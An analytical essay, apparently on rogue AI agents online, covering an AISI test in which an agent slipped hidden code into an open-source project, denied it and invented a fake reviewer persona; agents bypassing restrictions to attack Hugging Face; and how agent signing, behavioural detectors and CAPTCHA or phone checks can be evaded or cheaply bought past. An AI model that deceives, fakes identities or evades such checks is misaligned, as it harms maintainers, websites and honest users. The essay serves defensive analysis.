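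Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas, noticed the hidden code and posted a warning. The agent insisted the code was harmless. It then opened a second account as "Lena Brandt", supposedly an engineer in Germany, who claimed to have reviewed the code and found nothing wrong. A summary of the model's reasoning, which Willison (2026) reproduces from AISI's technical report, shows the agent timed this comment to look independent. In Reuters' *AI Agent Lied To A Student, And Then Created 'Fake Persona'*, Demir says he thought the agent was human and that the replies "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He ran the code in an isolated environment, checked it with Anthropic's Claude chatbot and stood by his warning. The project's maintainer, who decides which changes to accept, rejected the code.

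Gooding points out in *UK Cyber Test* that an agent can generate the evidence maintainers routinely rely on, such as a contributor's history and other users' feedback. In Spence's terms, these are poor signals because they are no longer much harder for a rogue agent to produce than for a legitimate contributor. Reading and running the code was what worked. AISI also recommends verifying outside code carefully, though it concedes that in several cases only human vigilance made the difference between failure and success.

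The case is weaker evidence about what agents would do in ordinary use. AISI had given the agents in this case open internet access and switched off the developers' safeguards against hacking, and an error in some prompts made the challenge look impossible by permitted means. It is also unclear how far the agent understood that its targets were real. Demir thought he was arguing with a person, so the case doesn't show anyone losing trust in legitimate agents.

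Reviewing every contribution becomes expensive if bad ones multiply. Suppose a good contribution is worth $50 to a project and each review takes $20 of the maintainer's time. Even if reviews catch every attack, the maintainer should stop accepting outside contributions once more than 60% of them are worthless or malicious.

Ignoring newcomers could save the maintainer time and might have kept out the agent, but it might also have kept out Demir, who caught it. He was a newcomer too, looking for projects to help with to improve his portfolio after more than 20 employers had turned him down for internships.

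### Experiments with lemons

Two recent experiments created markets where bad goods were hidden among good ones, and neither market collapsed. In *Agent Bazaar*, Karten, Crow and Jin (2026) had AI models play 12 sellers and 12 buyers of used cars. A single deceiver controlled some of the sellers and advertised poor cars as better ones. Buyers became more cautious when it controlled more sellers, but a good deal of trade continued. They made about 10 bids a round when it controlled 3 of the 12 sellers and about 6 when it controlled 9.

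Buyers could see ratings, and honest sellers kept nearly perfect ones, but the buyers didn't use them consistently. When Karten and colleagues instructed the buyers to compare each price with the claimed quality and to look at the seller's rating, the deceiver's share of revenue fell by roughly 30%, while the amount of trade stayed about the same. This suggests that better judgement can reduce fraud without driving away honest business. However, the number of sellers was fixed, so the experiment could not show whether honest ones would have left.

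The deceiver could also abandon any identity whose rating fell below 0.3 and start again with a new one at 0.8. A lower starting rating would have made this less useful, but it would also have hurt new honest sellers.

In *When Life Gives You AI, Will You Turn It Into A Market*, Erlei, Cau and colleagues (2026) asked 330 people, acting as buyers, to make 30 decisions each, such as whether a hotel review was fake. For each decision, participants could rely on themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems. Good systems were right 90% of the time, and bad ones ("lemons") 15%. Some participants saw accuracy labels, which were high for every good system but also for a third of the lemons.

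With 6 lemons among the 10 systems, choosing one with a high label raised the chance of getting a good system from 40% to 67%. With 9 lemons, choosing a high label gave only a 25% chance, because lemons with that label outnumbered good systems with it three to one. The labels significantly raised participants' earnings when there were 3 or 6 lemons, but not when there were 9. If identity checks on agents work similarly, a check that is adequate in normal times could become nearly useless in a severe outbreak, even if rogue agents get no better at passing it.

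Agents may also have to judge one another. *Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (2026) describes a planning agent that hires another agent from a public directory to summarise part of a contract. The second agent advertises this skill but returns a fluent, inaccurate summary. The planning agent can't inspect the model that wrote the summary, so it uses the summary anyway.

*Agents Require Metacognitive and Strategic Reasoning to Succeed* (2025) predicts that in a market where quality is hidden, new agents will be adopted more slowly, be paid less and get fewer chances to gain real-world experience. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) makes the same argument and models reputation as a remedy. But an agent needs work to build a reputation, and clients may want to see one before they hire it.

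### Brands, warranties, deposits, insurance and repeat dealing

People still buy used cars, and Akerlof describes several institutions that make such trade possible. Most have an equivalent for agents, but these equivalents tend to work better for large, established operators.

**Brands** let customers punish a company that disappoints them by buying less from it in future. Akerlof observes that chain restaurants cluster along highways, where few customers know the local places. A website that rarely sees agents could similarly admit only those from operators it recognises. It would not recognise a new operator, however careful that operator is. Brands also work only if the website can tell whose agent is visiting, which Muse's design prevents.

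Warranties are promises to pay for any damage an agent does. A provider whose agents cause a $200 loss once in 10,000 visits would pay an average of 2 cents a visit, while one whose agents cause such a loss once in 50 visits would pay $4. The promise therefore costs careless providers more, which makes it a good signal in Spence's sense. But a two-person company with $5,000 in the bank can cover only 25 such losses, and a rogue agent can make the same promise without intending to pay.

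**Deposits** avoid the problem of empty promises because the operator pays in advance. If a rogue agent stands to gain $200 and has a 50% chance of losing its deposit, the deposit has to be over $400 to deter it. Tying up $400 for a month at 12% annual interest costs $4. That is less than half a cent a visit for an operator whose agents make 1,000 visits, but someone whose agent visits once pays the full $4. The larger operator should arguably put down more, since its agents could do more damage before anyone noticed. A neutral party also has to decide when an operator forfeits its deposit, because a website that kept the money would have a reason to find fault.

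Insurance could back a small company's promises with an insurer's money. But the insurer would have to tell careful operators from careless ones, and without a claims history it may charge a careful newcomer the average rate for unknown operators. Akerlof notes that group insurance through employers selects healthy people and leaves out many who need cover most. Policies arranged through large agent platforms could leave out independent developers in the same way. A flaw in one popular model could also expose insurers to claims from thousands of operators at once.

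**Repeat dealing** is probably the most promising option for a small operator because it needs little money. Akerlof quotes a shopkeeper in a Hong Kong fishing village who gave credit to anyone who anchored regularly in the bay. A website could let a new agent spend $20 at first and raise the limit after each month without trouble. This would work fairly well against rogue agents that defenders shut down within days, but one that survived longer could behave well until its limit was worth abusing. An honest new agent would also have to start again at every website, unless websites shared their records.

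Sharing records would make entry easier but give power to whoever kept them. Akerlof warned in 1970 that institutions of this kind can lead to concentrations of power "with ill consequences of their own".

### Would the distrust last?

On the arithmetic above, the railway should readmit agents as soon as the rogue share falls below 1%, even if the outbreak hasn't ended. But a railway that refuses every agent stops seeing what agents do, so it may not find out that the share has fallen.

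The railway could run a trial with 1,000 agent visits. It would gain $990 if 0.5% of them were rogue and lose about $2,000 if 2% were. A large company can easily afford to risk that loss, but a small shop with 20 agent visits a month would need more than four years to collect the same evidence. Large websites would therefore probably reopen to agents first, and small ones might wait for their security company to change its default settings.

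Erlei and colleagues' results give some reason to expect people to adjust slowly. Their participants overestimated the number of lemons when there were few and underestimated it when there were many, and these beliefs barely changed over 30 rounds, even though participants learned after each decision whether it was right. Another group had full information and could always pick a system that was right 90% of the time, but delegated only 58% of decisions. The participants were individuals choosing AI systems with small sums at stake, and a company with a fraud department might learn faster.

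Competition should shorten distrust in retail. If one shop readmits agents and takes sales from another, the second has a reason to follow, though this pressure is weak while agents bring in as few orders as they did in 2026. A bank has less to gain from readmitting agents first, and with a threshold of 1 in 10,000 it would need a far larger trial to be confident that the danger had passed. Distrust would probably last longest at banks and at small websites whose owners never revisit their settings.

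## Whether signed requests would keep rogue agents out

A check on agents helps a website only if it is harder for rogue agents to pass than for legitimate ones. Web Bot Auth, the draft standard for agents to sign their web requests, does not clearly meet that condition, because anyone can create a signing key and publish it on their own website. How much it would hinder a rogue agent depends mostly on where the agent runs and whether it has any reason to sign.

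### How an agent signs a request

Meunier and Major (2026), in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic*, set out the version of 1 September 2026 for an IETF working group. Meunier works at Cloudflare and Major at Google. Suppose a travel company wants its agent to read the railway's timetable:

1. The company creates a pair of keys. The private key, which it keeps secret, makes signatures, and the public key checks them.
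2. It publishes the public key in a *key directory*, a file at a fixed place on its own web domain.
3. For each request, the agent puts together a short text. This contains the railway's domain name, the address of the key directory, the time of signing, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and a label for the standard. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry time no more than 24 hours away.
4. The agent signs the text with the private key and adds three headers, which are lines of information that travel with a web request. *Signature* holds the signature, *Signature-Input* lists what it covers, and *Signature-Agent* gives the address of the key directory.
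5. The railway fetches the directory from that address, unless it already has a recent copy. It finds the matching key and checks the signature and the expiry time. A company such as Cloudflare can do this on the railway's behalf.
6. The railway classes the request as verified, invalid or unverified. "Unverified" means that it could not decide, perhaps because the directory was offline. It then applies its own rules for the travel company's address, such as a limit on hourly requests.

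One permitted type of signature uses RSA, as in the Privacy Pass example but without the blinding. With the same toy values, suppose the number 5 stands for the agent's text. The agent would raise 5 to the secret power 7 and get the signature 14. The railway would cube 14 and get 5 back. If someone had altered the text so that its number was 6, the 5 from the signature would not match it.

A signature that covers only the railway's domain name works for any page or action on its site until it expires. Someone who copied the signature from a timetable request could use it to order a ticket in the agent's name. The agent can prevent this by also signing the page address and the contents of the order. Meunier and Major leave this optional, partly because most automated requests only fetch pages, but a railway that sells tickets to agents should require it.

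### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone holding a key from that directory signed the message. Meunier and Major state that it is no evidence of who operates the agent, "whether the Agent is benign", or whether anyone authorised the request. They also leave delegation to a separate standard. The railway therefore learns the travel company's address but not whether a traveller asked for the ticket. To establish that, it would need something like South and colleagues' delegation tokens.

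The signature does let a website recognise a party it has dealt with before. The railway will still know the travel company by its directory's address, even if the company replaces its keys or moves to other servers. The railway could therefore extend trust gradually, as the Hong Kong shopkeeper did.

### Adoption

Cloudflare has recognised signed requests from ChatGPT agent and a few other services since August 2025, and several other bot-detection companies now also check signatures. Meunier and Major list 11 tools for signing requests and three for checking them, including a module for Apache, a widely used web server. They do not estimate how many websites check signatures, and they note that most web requests are unsigned.

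Many agents do not sign their requests. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) studied seven browsing agents and named four that had not adopted the Web Bot Auth signing standard as of May: OpenAI's Atlas, Perplexity's Comet, and the open-source agents Browser Use and Skyvern. Some may have adopted it since. The standard is still a draft, which expires in March 2027 unless the working group renews or replaces it.

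### A rogue agent that does not sign

A rogue agent can leave out the signature and use an ordinary browser. According to Meunier and Major, a website's operator can't learn anything about the sender from an unsigned request, not even whether it is software. People's browsers don't sign requests either, so if the railway refused every unsigned request, it would turn away nearly all its customers.

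The railway could require signatures only at a separate entrance for agents, like the agent channels that Chan and colleagues propose. A rogue agent would then use the entrance for people, unless the railway could recognise it there by other means. Some legitimate agents would use that entrance too, such as Muse, which Meta designed to look like its user.

### A rogue agent with its own web address

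A rogue agent could also fully comply with the standard by registering a domain, publishing a key there and signing every request. Its signatures would all be valid, and a railway that admitted any agent with a valid signature would let it in.

If the railway admits only addresses it already knows, it keeps out the agent, but also honest newcomers. The allowlist is what excludes them, and signing only makes the allowlist reliable. If the railway instead lets unknown addresses in on probation, it can block the agent's address at the first sign of abuse, but the agent can then set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this, because they designed the protocol for honest clients that want websites to recognise them. They also provide no way for websites to share assessments of an agent.

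Under the rules for signed requests, a website must ignore any extra text at the end of a directory's address. Otherwise, an agent could create countless identities from one key file by varying that text. A new domain still gives the agent a new identity, so limits on new addresses have the same weakness as caps on ordinary accounts.

### A customer of a respectable platform

Agent platforms run agents for many customers and may sign all their requests with the same key. Suppose such a platform has 10,000 customers and one of them releases a rogue agent that sends requests to a railway. The railway sees valid signatures from a company it trusts. It can either tolerate the rogue agent or block the platform, which would also shut out the other 9,999 customers.

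Cloudflare calls this the problem of transitive trust, because a website that trusts the platform must also trust people it knows nothing about. To address this, Lee and Becker propose a header that names the operator behind each request. Web Bot Auth would let the platform sign this header, so nobody could alter the name on the way to the railway. But the signature would show only that the platform supplied the name, which could still be false if the platform accepts customers under invented names.

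The platform could also publish each customer's keys at a separate address on its domain, so that the railway could block one customer and keep serving the rest. This would reduce the customer's privacy, because every website would see the same address and could share information about the customer with other websites. Meunier and Major warn that a key tied to a particular person can be used for tracking, and suggest keys that represent a company or a role instead. A small business could reasonably accept being recognisable in this way, but a traveller with a personal agent may not want to, and anonymous credentials would suit her better.

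Some requests carry two signatures. Meunier and Major give the example of Alice, whose agent uses a browser that another company runs on its own servers. Her agent signs the request, and the browser company adds a second signature that covers both the request and the first signature. The website can then confirm that the company forwarded a request signed by the agent, but not whether the agent had authorised the company to act for it.

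### An agent inside a respectable provider

Signing requests would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face. The agents responsible were running inside OpenAI, whose address most allowlists would probably include. If OpenAI had signed all traffic leaving its network, the malicious requests would have carried valid signatures. The agents might also have bypassed the signing system, as they did other restrictions, and sent unsigned requests.

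Signatures could have shortened the investigation, however. Nobody connected the attack to OpenAI for several days, but a valid signature in Hugging Face's records would have pointed to OpenAI immediately. OpenAI could hardly have disputed it unless someone had stolen the private key. This only works if a provider signs traffic at a point its agents cannot bypass and keeps the key where they cannot reach it.

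The requests of a legitimate agent that a malicious web page has hijacked would remain validly signed too.

### Recognising agents by their behaviour

Since a rogue agent can avoid signing its requests, a website also needs a way to recognise unsigned agents. Wang and colleagues built a test website that recorded how visitors typed, scrolled and moved the mouse. Seven agents each made 1,000 visits, divided among booking a flight, shopping and posting in a forum. Another 546 visits came from 56 students. The researchers then trained a classifier, a program that learns to sort examples into categories, to tell whether a person or an agent had made each visit and, if it was an agent, which of the seven.

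People typed more slowly and much less evenly than any agent, and several agents pasted text or filled in fields without typing. People moved the mouse in continuous curves, while the agents' pointers jumped straight to whatever they clicked.

Classifiers of this kind receive an F1 score between 0 and 1, which is high only if they find most members of each category and are usually right when they name one. Using behaviour alone, the classifier scored 0.9994. It scored only 0.82 from a browser's technical details, such as screen size and fonts, because several agents had the same ones. The scores from behaviour fell sharply when Wang and colleagues trained the classifier on two of the tasks and tested it on the third:

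| Test | Behaviour alone | Behaviour and browser details |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks it had trained on | 0.9994 | 1.00 |
| Unfamiliar forum task | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| Unfamiliar shopping task | 0.74 | 0.97 |
| Unfamiliar flight booking | 0.63 | 0.97 |

A real website is an unfamiliar task for a classifier trained elsewhere, so the lower rows are the better guide. The right-hand column is probably still too optimistic. Wang and colleagues found that the browser details mostly reflected the computers they had run the agents on, and agents on thousands of household machines would look far more varied.

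The classifier also needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best score, or about one minute if it had browser details as well. Most of the agents finished a task within three minutes, so a shop relying on behaviour alone might not be sure a visitor was an agent until it was checking out.

In *Whose Agent Are You?*, Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026) combined a visitor's behaviour on the page with evidence that is available sooner: the timing of its requests, the headers it sent, and the settings its software proposed for the encrypted connection. They studied six agents with 30 visits each, 30 people, and three conventional crawlers with 90 visits in total. Behaviour distinguished the agents from the people with 100% accuracy. After three requests, the combined evidence already gave an F1 score above 0.6, mostly because of the headers and connection settings. The headers and settings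 were little help in telling the Anthropic, Google and OpenAI agents apart, because those agents' connections looked almost identical.

The perfect score is partly a result of how the test was set up. Four of the six agents skipped the last page on every visit, and the classifier's data included which pages each visitor had opened, so it could have recognised many visits by a quirk that would not appear on an ordinary website. All 30 people also used the researchers' own laptop, so the classifier may partly have learned to recognise that laptop's connection. When Kang and colleagues removed details that might give away the source, the F1 score for recognising people from connection settings fell from 0.97 to 0.84, though behaviour still separated people from agents perfectly.

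Thirty people are also too few to show that mistakes are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one person in ten would still have about a 4% chance of getting all 30 right.

### Mistakes at the scale of a real website

When most visitors are people, a detector with a small error rate can still flag many of them by mistake. Suppose the railway has 100,000 visits a day, of which 1,000 come from unsigned agents. A detector that catches 95% of the agents and wrongly flags 1% of the people would flag 950 agents and 990 people, so more than half of the flagged visitors would be human customers. The railway could send all the flagged visitors a confirmation request, but it could not sensibly refuse them.

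The 950 agents would not all be rogue either. Fingerprinting identifies the software, and a traveller's agent and a rogue one may both run Browser Use. If 10 of the 950 were rogue, the railway would not know which 10. Detection therefore lets a website treat unsigned agents differently from people, but the website needs evidence about who sent the agents or what they are trying to do to separate legitimate ones from rogue ones.

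### Why the scores may not last

None of the agents in these studies was trying to hide. Wang and colleagues conclude that current agents, as supplied by their makers, do not actively evade detection, and they expect the differences between agents and people to shrink as agents get better at imitating people. Their classifier has only eight categories, one for each of seven agents and one for humans, so it would have to label a rogue agent running unfamiliar software as one of those seven agents or as human.

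Kang and colleagues argue that imitation would be hard, because an agent would have to get its connection settings, headers, timing and behaviour right all at once, and any mismatch could expose it. This is plausible, but they leave testing against an adapting agent to future work. They also did not test the classifier on later versions of the same agents, whose behaviour could change with any update.

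Detection might become less effective during an outbreak even if no rogue agent tried to evade it. If copies of an agent differ slightly in how they use a browser, websites will block the conspicuous ones first, and those that remain will be harder to recognise. This is conjecture, since nobody has observed it in AI agents. If it did happen, a detector's accuracy against the agents it had already caught would be a poor guide to how many it was missing.

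### Cloudflare's Precursor

On 13 July 2026, Cloudflare began rolling out Precursor, a behavioural detection system, to all its customers. It adds a script to a website's pages that tracks signals such as mouse movements and keyboard timing throughout a visit, according to InfoQ's *Cloudflare's Precursor Detects Bots and AI Agents Through Continuous Behavioral Analysis* (2026). Unlike a CAPTCHA, which checks a visitor once, Precursor lets a website withdraw a visitor's clearance later if the behaviour changes, according to Cloudflare's *Precursor introduces session-based bot detection* (2026).

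Lee and Elmore report in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that Precursor made 206 million evaluations in one 24-hour period across 73,438 zones (roughly, domains), or about 2,800 per zone. They also report that suspicious behaviour often begins partway through a visit, where a single check at the start would miss it. They give no accuracy figure or false-alarm rate, so Precursor's performance can't be compared with that of the academic classifiers. Before Precursor existed, Wang and colleagues tested Cloudflare's free bot controls, which fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, probably because Manus identifies itself.

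Cloudflare has an advantage over a university test because it sees traffic from a large part of the web and can update its detection continuously. In *Introducing Precursor*, Elmore and Wolters describe the contest with bot makers as "an adversarial game" in which each side keeps adapting to the other. Lee and Elmore hope to win it by making imitation take too many resources, since a bot would have to behave like a person over many pages instead of passing one test. A rogue agent with a valuable target might still find imitation worthwhile.

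Lee and Elmore also found that many visits switch between a person and an agent. A customer might browse a shop herself and then have an agent check out. Precursor could have trouble distinguishing this from a thief's software taking over her account. Lee and Elmore warn site owners against blocking customers they want to keep.

Misidentifying a legitimate agent could soon have worse consequences than a blocked page. By the end of 2026, Cloudflare plans to offer websites new ways to respond to bots, including random refusals and false content such as invented prices. It intends these for malicious bots and would put welcome ones, such as shopping agents, in a queue. If it mistook a traveller's unsigned agent for a malicious bot, the agent might report a fare that did not exist, with no indication of why. Signing the agent's requests would give its provider some protection against this, provided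 the website welcomes agents it recognises.

### Proving that a visitor is an agent

Some services want agents as customers and worry mainly about simple scripts that flood them with junk. *Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) proposes a test for these services that works like a CAPTCHA in reverse. A visitor has to show that a language model is taking part, for example by reading a report of several hundred words and answering a question about it. Eight models answered 96.5% of such questions correctly, while two simple text-matching scripts got 21% and 4% right. The models used an average of about 1,650 tokens (the units of text AI companies charge for) per question, so each attempt costs a small amount of money.

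Xu and Li also tried to recognise agents from their behaviour. They collected 720 visits to a test shop by 12 people, six kinds of conventional bot and three kinds of agent. Their four classifiers averaged 95.8% accuracy on tasks and people that were not in the training data. The classifiers sometimes confused bots and agents with each other but never confused either with a person, though the test included only four people.

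This test would do little against a rogue agent, which runs on a language model and so can pass without cheating. Xu and Li acknowledge that malicious agents could pass, and that a program could use a model once to get in and then continue as a script. In an outbreak, the test might still reduce junk from scripts, but a service would need something else to keep out rogue agents.

### Stopping impersonation

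Signing is most useful against programs that pretend to be a known agent. Any program can copy ChatGPT-User's user-agent string. Internet addresses are harder to fake, but many providers rent theirs from cloud companies, so an address may not show which company is using it. An impostor that copies a signing agent's name can't sign requests as that agent without the agent's private key.

For this to work, websites have to match the key and the address together, as Meunier and Major require. Suppose the railway has stored an impostor's own key from an earlier visit, and the impostor then sends a request that gives OpenAI's address. If the railway looked up keys by their identifiers alone, it would find the stored key, accept the signature and credit the request to OpenAI, which would have no way to notice or prevent it.

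Impersonation would matter more in an outbreak, because it would harm the agents whose names the impostors used. Suppose the railway gets 1,000 visits a day under a well-known agent's name, and 50 of them come from rogue agents. That 5% share is well above the railway's break-even point of about 1%, so the railway should refuse every visitor using that name. If the real provider signs all its requests, the railway can turn away the 50 impostors and keep serving the other 950.

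The provider has to sign all its traffic. If it signed only half, the railway would have to turn away genuine visits or let the impostors in. Even if the provider signed everything, the impostors could come back posing as ordinary browsers or using their own addresses. But they could no longer rely on the provider's reputation, and the provider would not be blamed for what they did.

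## What it costs to get past an identity check

A rogue agent that poses as an ordinary customer still has to pass the checks that websites run on new accounts. Spammers and fraudsters have been paying to get past these checks for about twenty years, so many of the prices are public, and the price of a solved CAPTCHA is the best documented.

### Hiring people to solve CAPTCHAs

The computer scientist Luis von Ahn and his colleagues introduced the term CAPTCHA in 2000. A good CAPTCHA had to be easy for people to solve, hard for software to solve, and easy for a computer to generate and grade. Websites used them to stop spammers' programs from opening free accounts by the thousand.

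A CAPTCHA tests whether a person solved it, but not whether that person is the one visiting the site. In *Re: CAPTCHAs*, Motoyama, Levchenko and colleagues (2010) studied the industry that exploits this gap. For about five months they sent puzzles from popular websites to eight solving services, one every five minutes, and also signed up as workers. The services charged between $1 and $20 for 1,000 solutions. A typical answer came back in 14 seconds, and at most services 86% to 89% of answers were correct.

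Competition cut what solvers could earn per 1,000 puzzles from $10 in 2007 to about 75 cents in 2010, as employers turned from Eastern Europe to Bangladesh, China, India and Vietnam.

Software was more expensive than human workers at the time. Motoyama and colleagues considered a program that cost $10,000 to write and solved 30% of puzzles of one type. It would need more than 65 million attempts to become cheaper than workers paid 50 cents per 1,000 puzzles. Websites usually noticed such programs and changed their puzzles long before that. The operator of one solving service had tried software and called it "a big waste of time".

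The price of having people solve CAPTCHAs had barely changed by January 2012, when Boing Boing's *Virtual sweatshops versus CAPTCHAs* (2012) reported 70 cents to $1 per 1,000. According to Krebs on Security (2012), CAPTCHAs would not stop automated sign-ups as long as people were willing to solve them for pennies a day.

### People and bots in 2023

Software later caught up. Searles, Nakatsuka and colleagues (2023), in *An Empirical Study & Evaluation of Modern CAPTCHAs*, had 1,400 people solve 14,000 CAPTCHAs of the kinds in use on popular websites, and compared them with the best published results for bots:

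| Type of CAPTCHA | People: seconds | People: accuracy | Bots: seconds | Bots: accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's reCAPTCHA, tick a box | 3.1–4.9 | 71–85% | 1.4 | 100% |
| Google's reCAPTCHA, choose images | 15–26 | 81% | 17.5 | 85% |
| hCaptcha, choose images | 18–32 | 71–81% | 14.9 | 98% |
| Distorted text | 9–15.3 | 50–84% | under 1 | 99.8% |

The bot figures come from earlier papers that used their own samples of puzzles, so they aren't directly comparable with the human figures. The human accuracy for distorted text is a proxy that measures how often people agreed on an answer, and it rises to between 73% and 93% if capitalization is ignored. Even so, these CAPTCHAs were clearly no longer hard for software.

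CAPTCHAs still take up honest visitors' time. In a follow-up study, 174 of 574 participants gave up before finishing, and those who met the CAPTCHAs while creating accounts were more than twice as likely to quit as those just asked to solve them. The participants were earning small sums for a task they didn't care about, so a traveller who needs a ticket would probably be more patient. *Dazed & Confused* (2023), a 13-month study of more than 3,600 people using one version of reCAPTCHA, recommended that websites abandon it.

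If a customer's time is worth $18 an hour, a 20-second puzzle costs her 10 cents. A spammer who pays $1 per 1,000 solutions spends a tenth of a cent on each, a hundredth as much. The puzzle fails Spence's test of a useful signal, which requires the signal to cost legitimate users less than impostors.

### AI models on CAPTCHAs

The bots of 2023 were mostly specialised programs, so each new type of puzzle could force their makers to start again. General AI models could remove that expense, because one model can attempt a puzzle it has never seen. *Open CaptchaWorld* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2025) tested models on 225 puzzles of 20 types. The best model, OpenAI's o3, solved 40%, while people solved 93.3%.

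Less than a year later, Liu, Luo and colleagues (2026) reported in *Next-Gen CAPTCHAs* that leading models solved 80% to 90% of "Bingo" puzzles, in which the visitor swaps two squares to complete a row. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 scored 100% on an easier puzzle that involves choosing an animal. Slightly older models did worse on Google's live reCAPTCHA. In Roundtable's *Benchmarking Leading AI Agents Against CAPTCHAs*, Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded 60% of the time and Gemini 2.5 Pro 56%, while GPT-5 often ran out of time because it reasoned for so long. Roundtable sells a competing product, so it has an interest in showing that CAPTCHAs fail.

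Liu and colleagues then designed 27 new types of puzzle around things models do badly, such as counting holes, dragging jigsaw pieces and recognising a shape visible only while it moves. People solved 98.8% of the puzzles, in 31 seconds on average, while the best model, GPT-5.2, solved 5.9%. The gap is partly due to how they chose the puzzles, because they discarded any type on which Gemini 3 Flash scored 30% or more in a trial.

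They also argue that attacking the new puzzles would be ruinously expensive, because GPT-5.2 cost about $3,122 to run. But their cheapest model, Gemini 3 Flash, cost $6.50 for all 519 puzzles, and its scores imply that it solved about 14, or one for every 46 cents. That is hundreds of times what human solvers used to charge, but it would not stop anyone who expected to make $50 from an account. A site could stop this particular attack by blocking visitors after a few failures, since the model failed about 36 times for each success.

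Checking how a visitor solves the puzzle makes the test harder. *HLL* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2026) tested eight models on simulated CAPTCHAs of ten types, and Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90% of them on uncluttered pages. For eight of the types, it also tested a stricter version that accepted a correct answer only if the clicks and drags looked like a real attempt. Opus 4.6's success rate on those eight types fell from 88% to 23.8% under the stricter version, where Gemini 3.1 Pro did best with 45%. At a 45% success rate, a visitor allowed three independent tries would get through 83% of the time.

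Developers have released stronger models since these tests, so the scores may already be too low. But a rogue agent does not need to solve the puzzles itself if it can pay a person to do it. In December 2009 Microsoft introduced a puzzle that asked visitors to tell cats from dogs. According to Motoyama and colleagues, one solving service added it within five weeks and charged $4 per 1,000, twice its normal price. Puzzles that take people 31 seconds might cost about the same. At that price, even a CAPTCHA that no AI model could solve would add less than a cent to the cost of a visit.

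### The price of a phone number

Many websites therefore ask new customers for a phone number and text them a code. This used to be an effective second check. By 2010 Google was asking for a code when, for instance, someone opened several accounts from one internet address. Black-market Gmail accounts, which had sold for $8 per 1,000, had become hard to find at any price, though Motoyama and colleagues had only anecdotal evidence of the shortage.

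A market in phone verification has since developed. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (2025), a paper in *Science*, describes the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index, which tracks the market's daily prices for more than 500 platforms in 197 countries. The researchers identified 17 sellers, concentrated on the ten with the most traffic, and use four at a time to calculate the index. The University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* gives average prices for the year to July 2025. One verification cost $4.93 in Japan and $3.24 in Australia, but 26 cents in the United States, 10 cents in Britain and 8 cents in Russia. By platform, the global average was 8 cents for Meta and Shopify, 12 cents for Amazon and $1.02 for WhatsApp. Jon Roozenbeek, who co-led the study, calls the costs "absolutely trivial" in The Jerusalem Post.

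These are list prices, and some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify American Facebook accounts, one large seller's numbers worked 21% of the time and another's more than 90%. If a buyer paid 26 cents for every attempt, a working verification would cost $1.24 from the first seller and at most 29 cents from the second. Much of the difference came from the type of number. Platforms have learned to recognise many virtual numbers, which companies can buy in bulk, but a number on a physical SIM card looks like any other customer's.

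Physical cards are also why prices differ so much between countries. SIM cards cost more in Japan and Australia, where buyers have to show photo ID. But a country's strict rules protect a website only if the site refuses numbers from other countries. A rogue agent can use a British number for about 10 cents on a Japanese railway's site that accepts foreign numbers. Accepting only Japanese numbers would raise the price to $4.93, but the railway would turn away many tourists. Sellers can also spread the cost of one SIM card across hundreds of platforms, much as a rented personhood credential could serve many websites.

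Governments have begun to act against the sellers. In April 2025 Britain became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms, the banks of SIM cards used in this trade. Russia banned people from registering accounts for others, and by September 2025 the sellers had suspended Russian numbers. They kept offering numbers from other countries, which suggests that a national ban mostly moves the trade elsewhere.

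A buyer also needs an internet address that looks ordinary. Some of these sellers route traffic through mobile networks to disguise where it comes from, and residential proxies do the same through home connections. The address can be a small part of the total cost if accounts share it. For example, an address that cost $5 and served 50 accounts before a website blocked it would add 10 cents to the cost of each account.

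### How quickly a ban has to come

An identity check deters abuse when an account costs more than it earns before the website bans it. If an account costs *C* and earns *e* a day, the operator loses money when the ban comes in fewer than *C*/*e* days. At 30 cents an account and 5 cents a day, the operator breaks even after six days.

Using the Cambridge averages as the whole cost of an account, a website would have to ban abusers this quickly:

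| Where the number is registered | Price | If the account earns 5 cents a day | If it earns $1 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | $0.10 | 2 days | 2.4 hours |
| United States | $0.26 | 5.2 days | 6.2 hours |
| Australia | $3.24 | 65 days | 3.2 days |
| Japan | $4.93 | 99 days | 4.9 days |

A website rarely catches all abusive accounts at the same age. If it catches a constant share of them each day, the average account lasts one day divided by that share. With the 30-cent account, the website has to catch at least one in six accounts each day.

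A higher price for getting past an identity check gives a website more time to gather evidence. Agent detectors need to watch a visitor for a while before they become accurate, and a website that has to decide within 2.4 hours will ban more honest newcomers than one that can wait five days. Honest customers also pay the higher price, but only once, while an operator pays again after every ban.

Some abuse happens too quickly for a ban to prevent it. If a thief can use a stolen card to buy $200 of goods in a new account's first hour, having to pay $4.93 for a phone number instead of 26 cents won't deter them. The website has to limit what people can get with a new account, for instance by holding the first order until the payment clears.

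Motoyama and colleagues use the same reasoning to decide when a second check is worthwhile. They rely on a rough estimate by Kanich and colleagues that a spam email earned about a thousandth of a cent. At that rate, an account whose CAPTCHA cost a tenth of a cent to solve would break even after 100 messages. A provider could wait until about that point to ask for a phone number. Most honest customers would never reach the second check, but a spammer would face it just before the account became profitable.

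These prices also weaken the threat of taking away an operator's identity, because a replacement account at many websites costs less than 30 cents. An old account with a good record is worth more, but only if websites give it privileges that new accounts lack.

### RepliBench's sign-up and identity tests

Opening a bank account takes more than a phone number. AISI's *RepliBench* tested several steps an agent would need to take to obtain money and computing power. In one task, the model signed up for an account with Amazon Web Services, which rents out computers. AISI simulated the email and text-message checks, so the test could not show whether an agent could get a real phone number.

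Another task imitated a simple version of the "know your customer" check that banks use. The model had to produce a photograph of a fake identity document and a matching selfie. All seven models failed, and many drew crude cards out of simple shapes. They did well at using cloud companies' websites and sending cryptocurrency, and had some success persuading simulated people to give them money. AISI concluded that without "human enablers" the models would face significant barriers to ordinary financial services.

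This result is old. Better image generators came out after the tests, and AISI predicted that scores on the identity check would improve substantially. A stricter check could still defeat a good forgery, for example by comparing the document with government records or asking the customer to appear in person.

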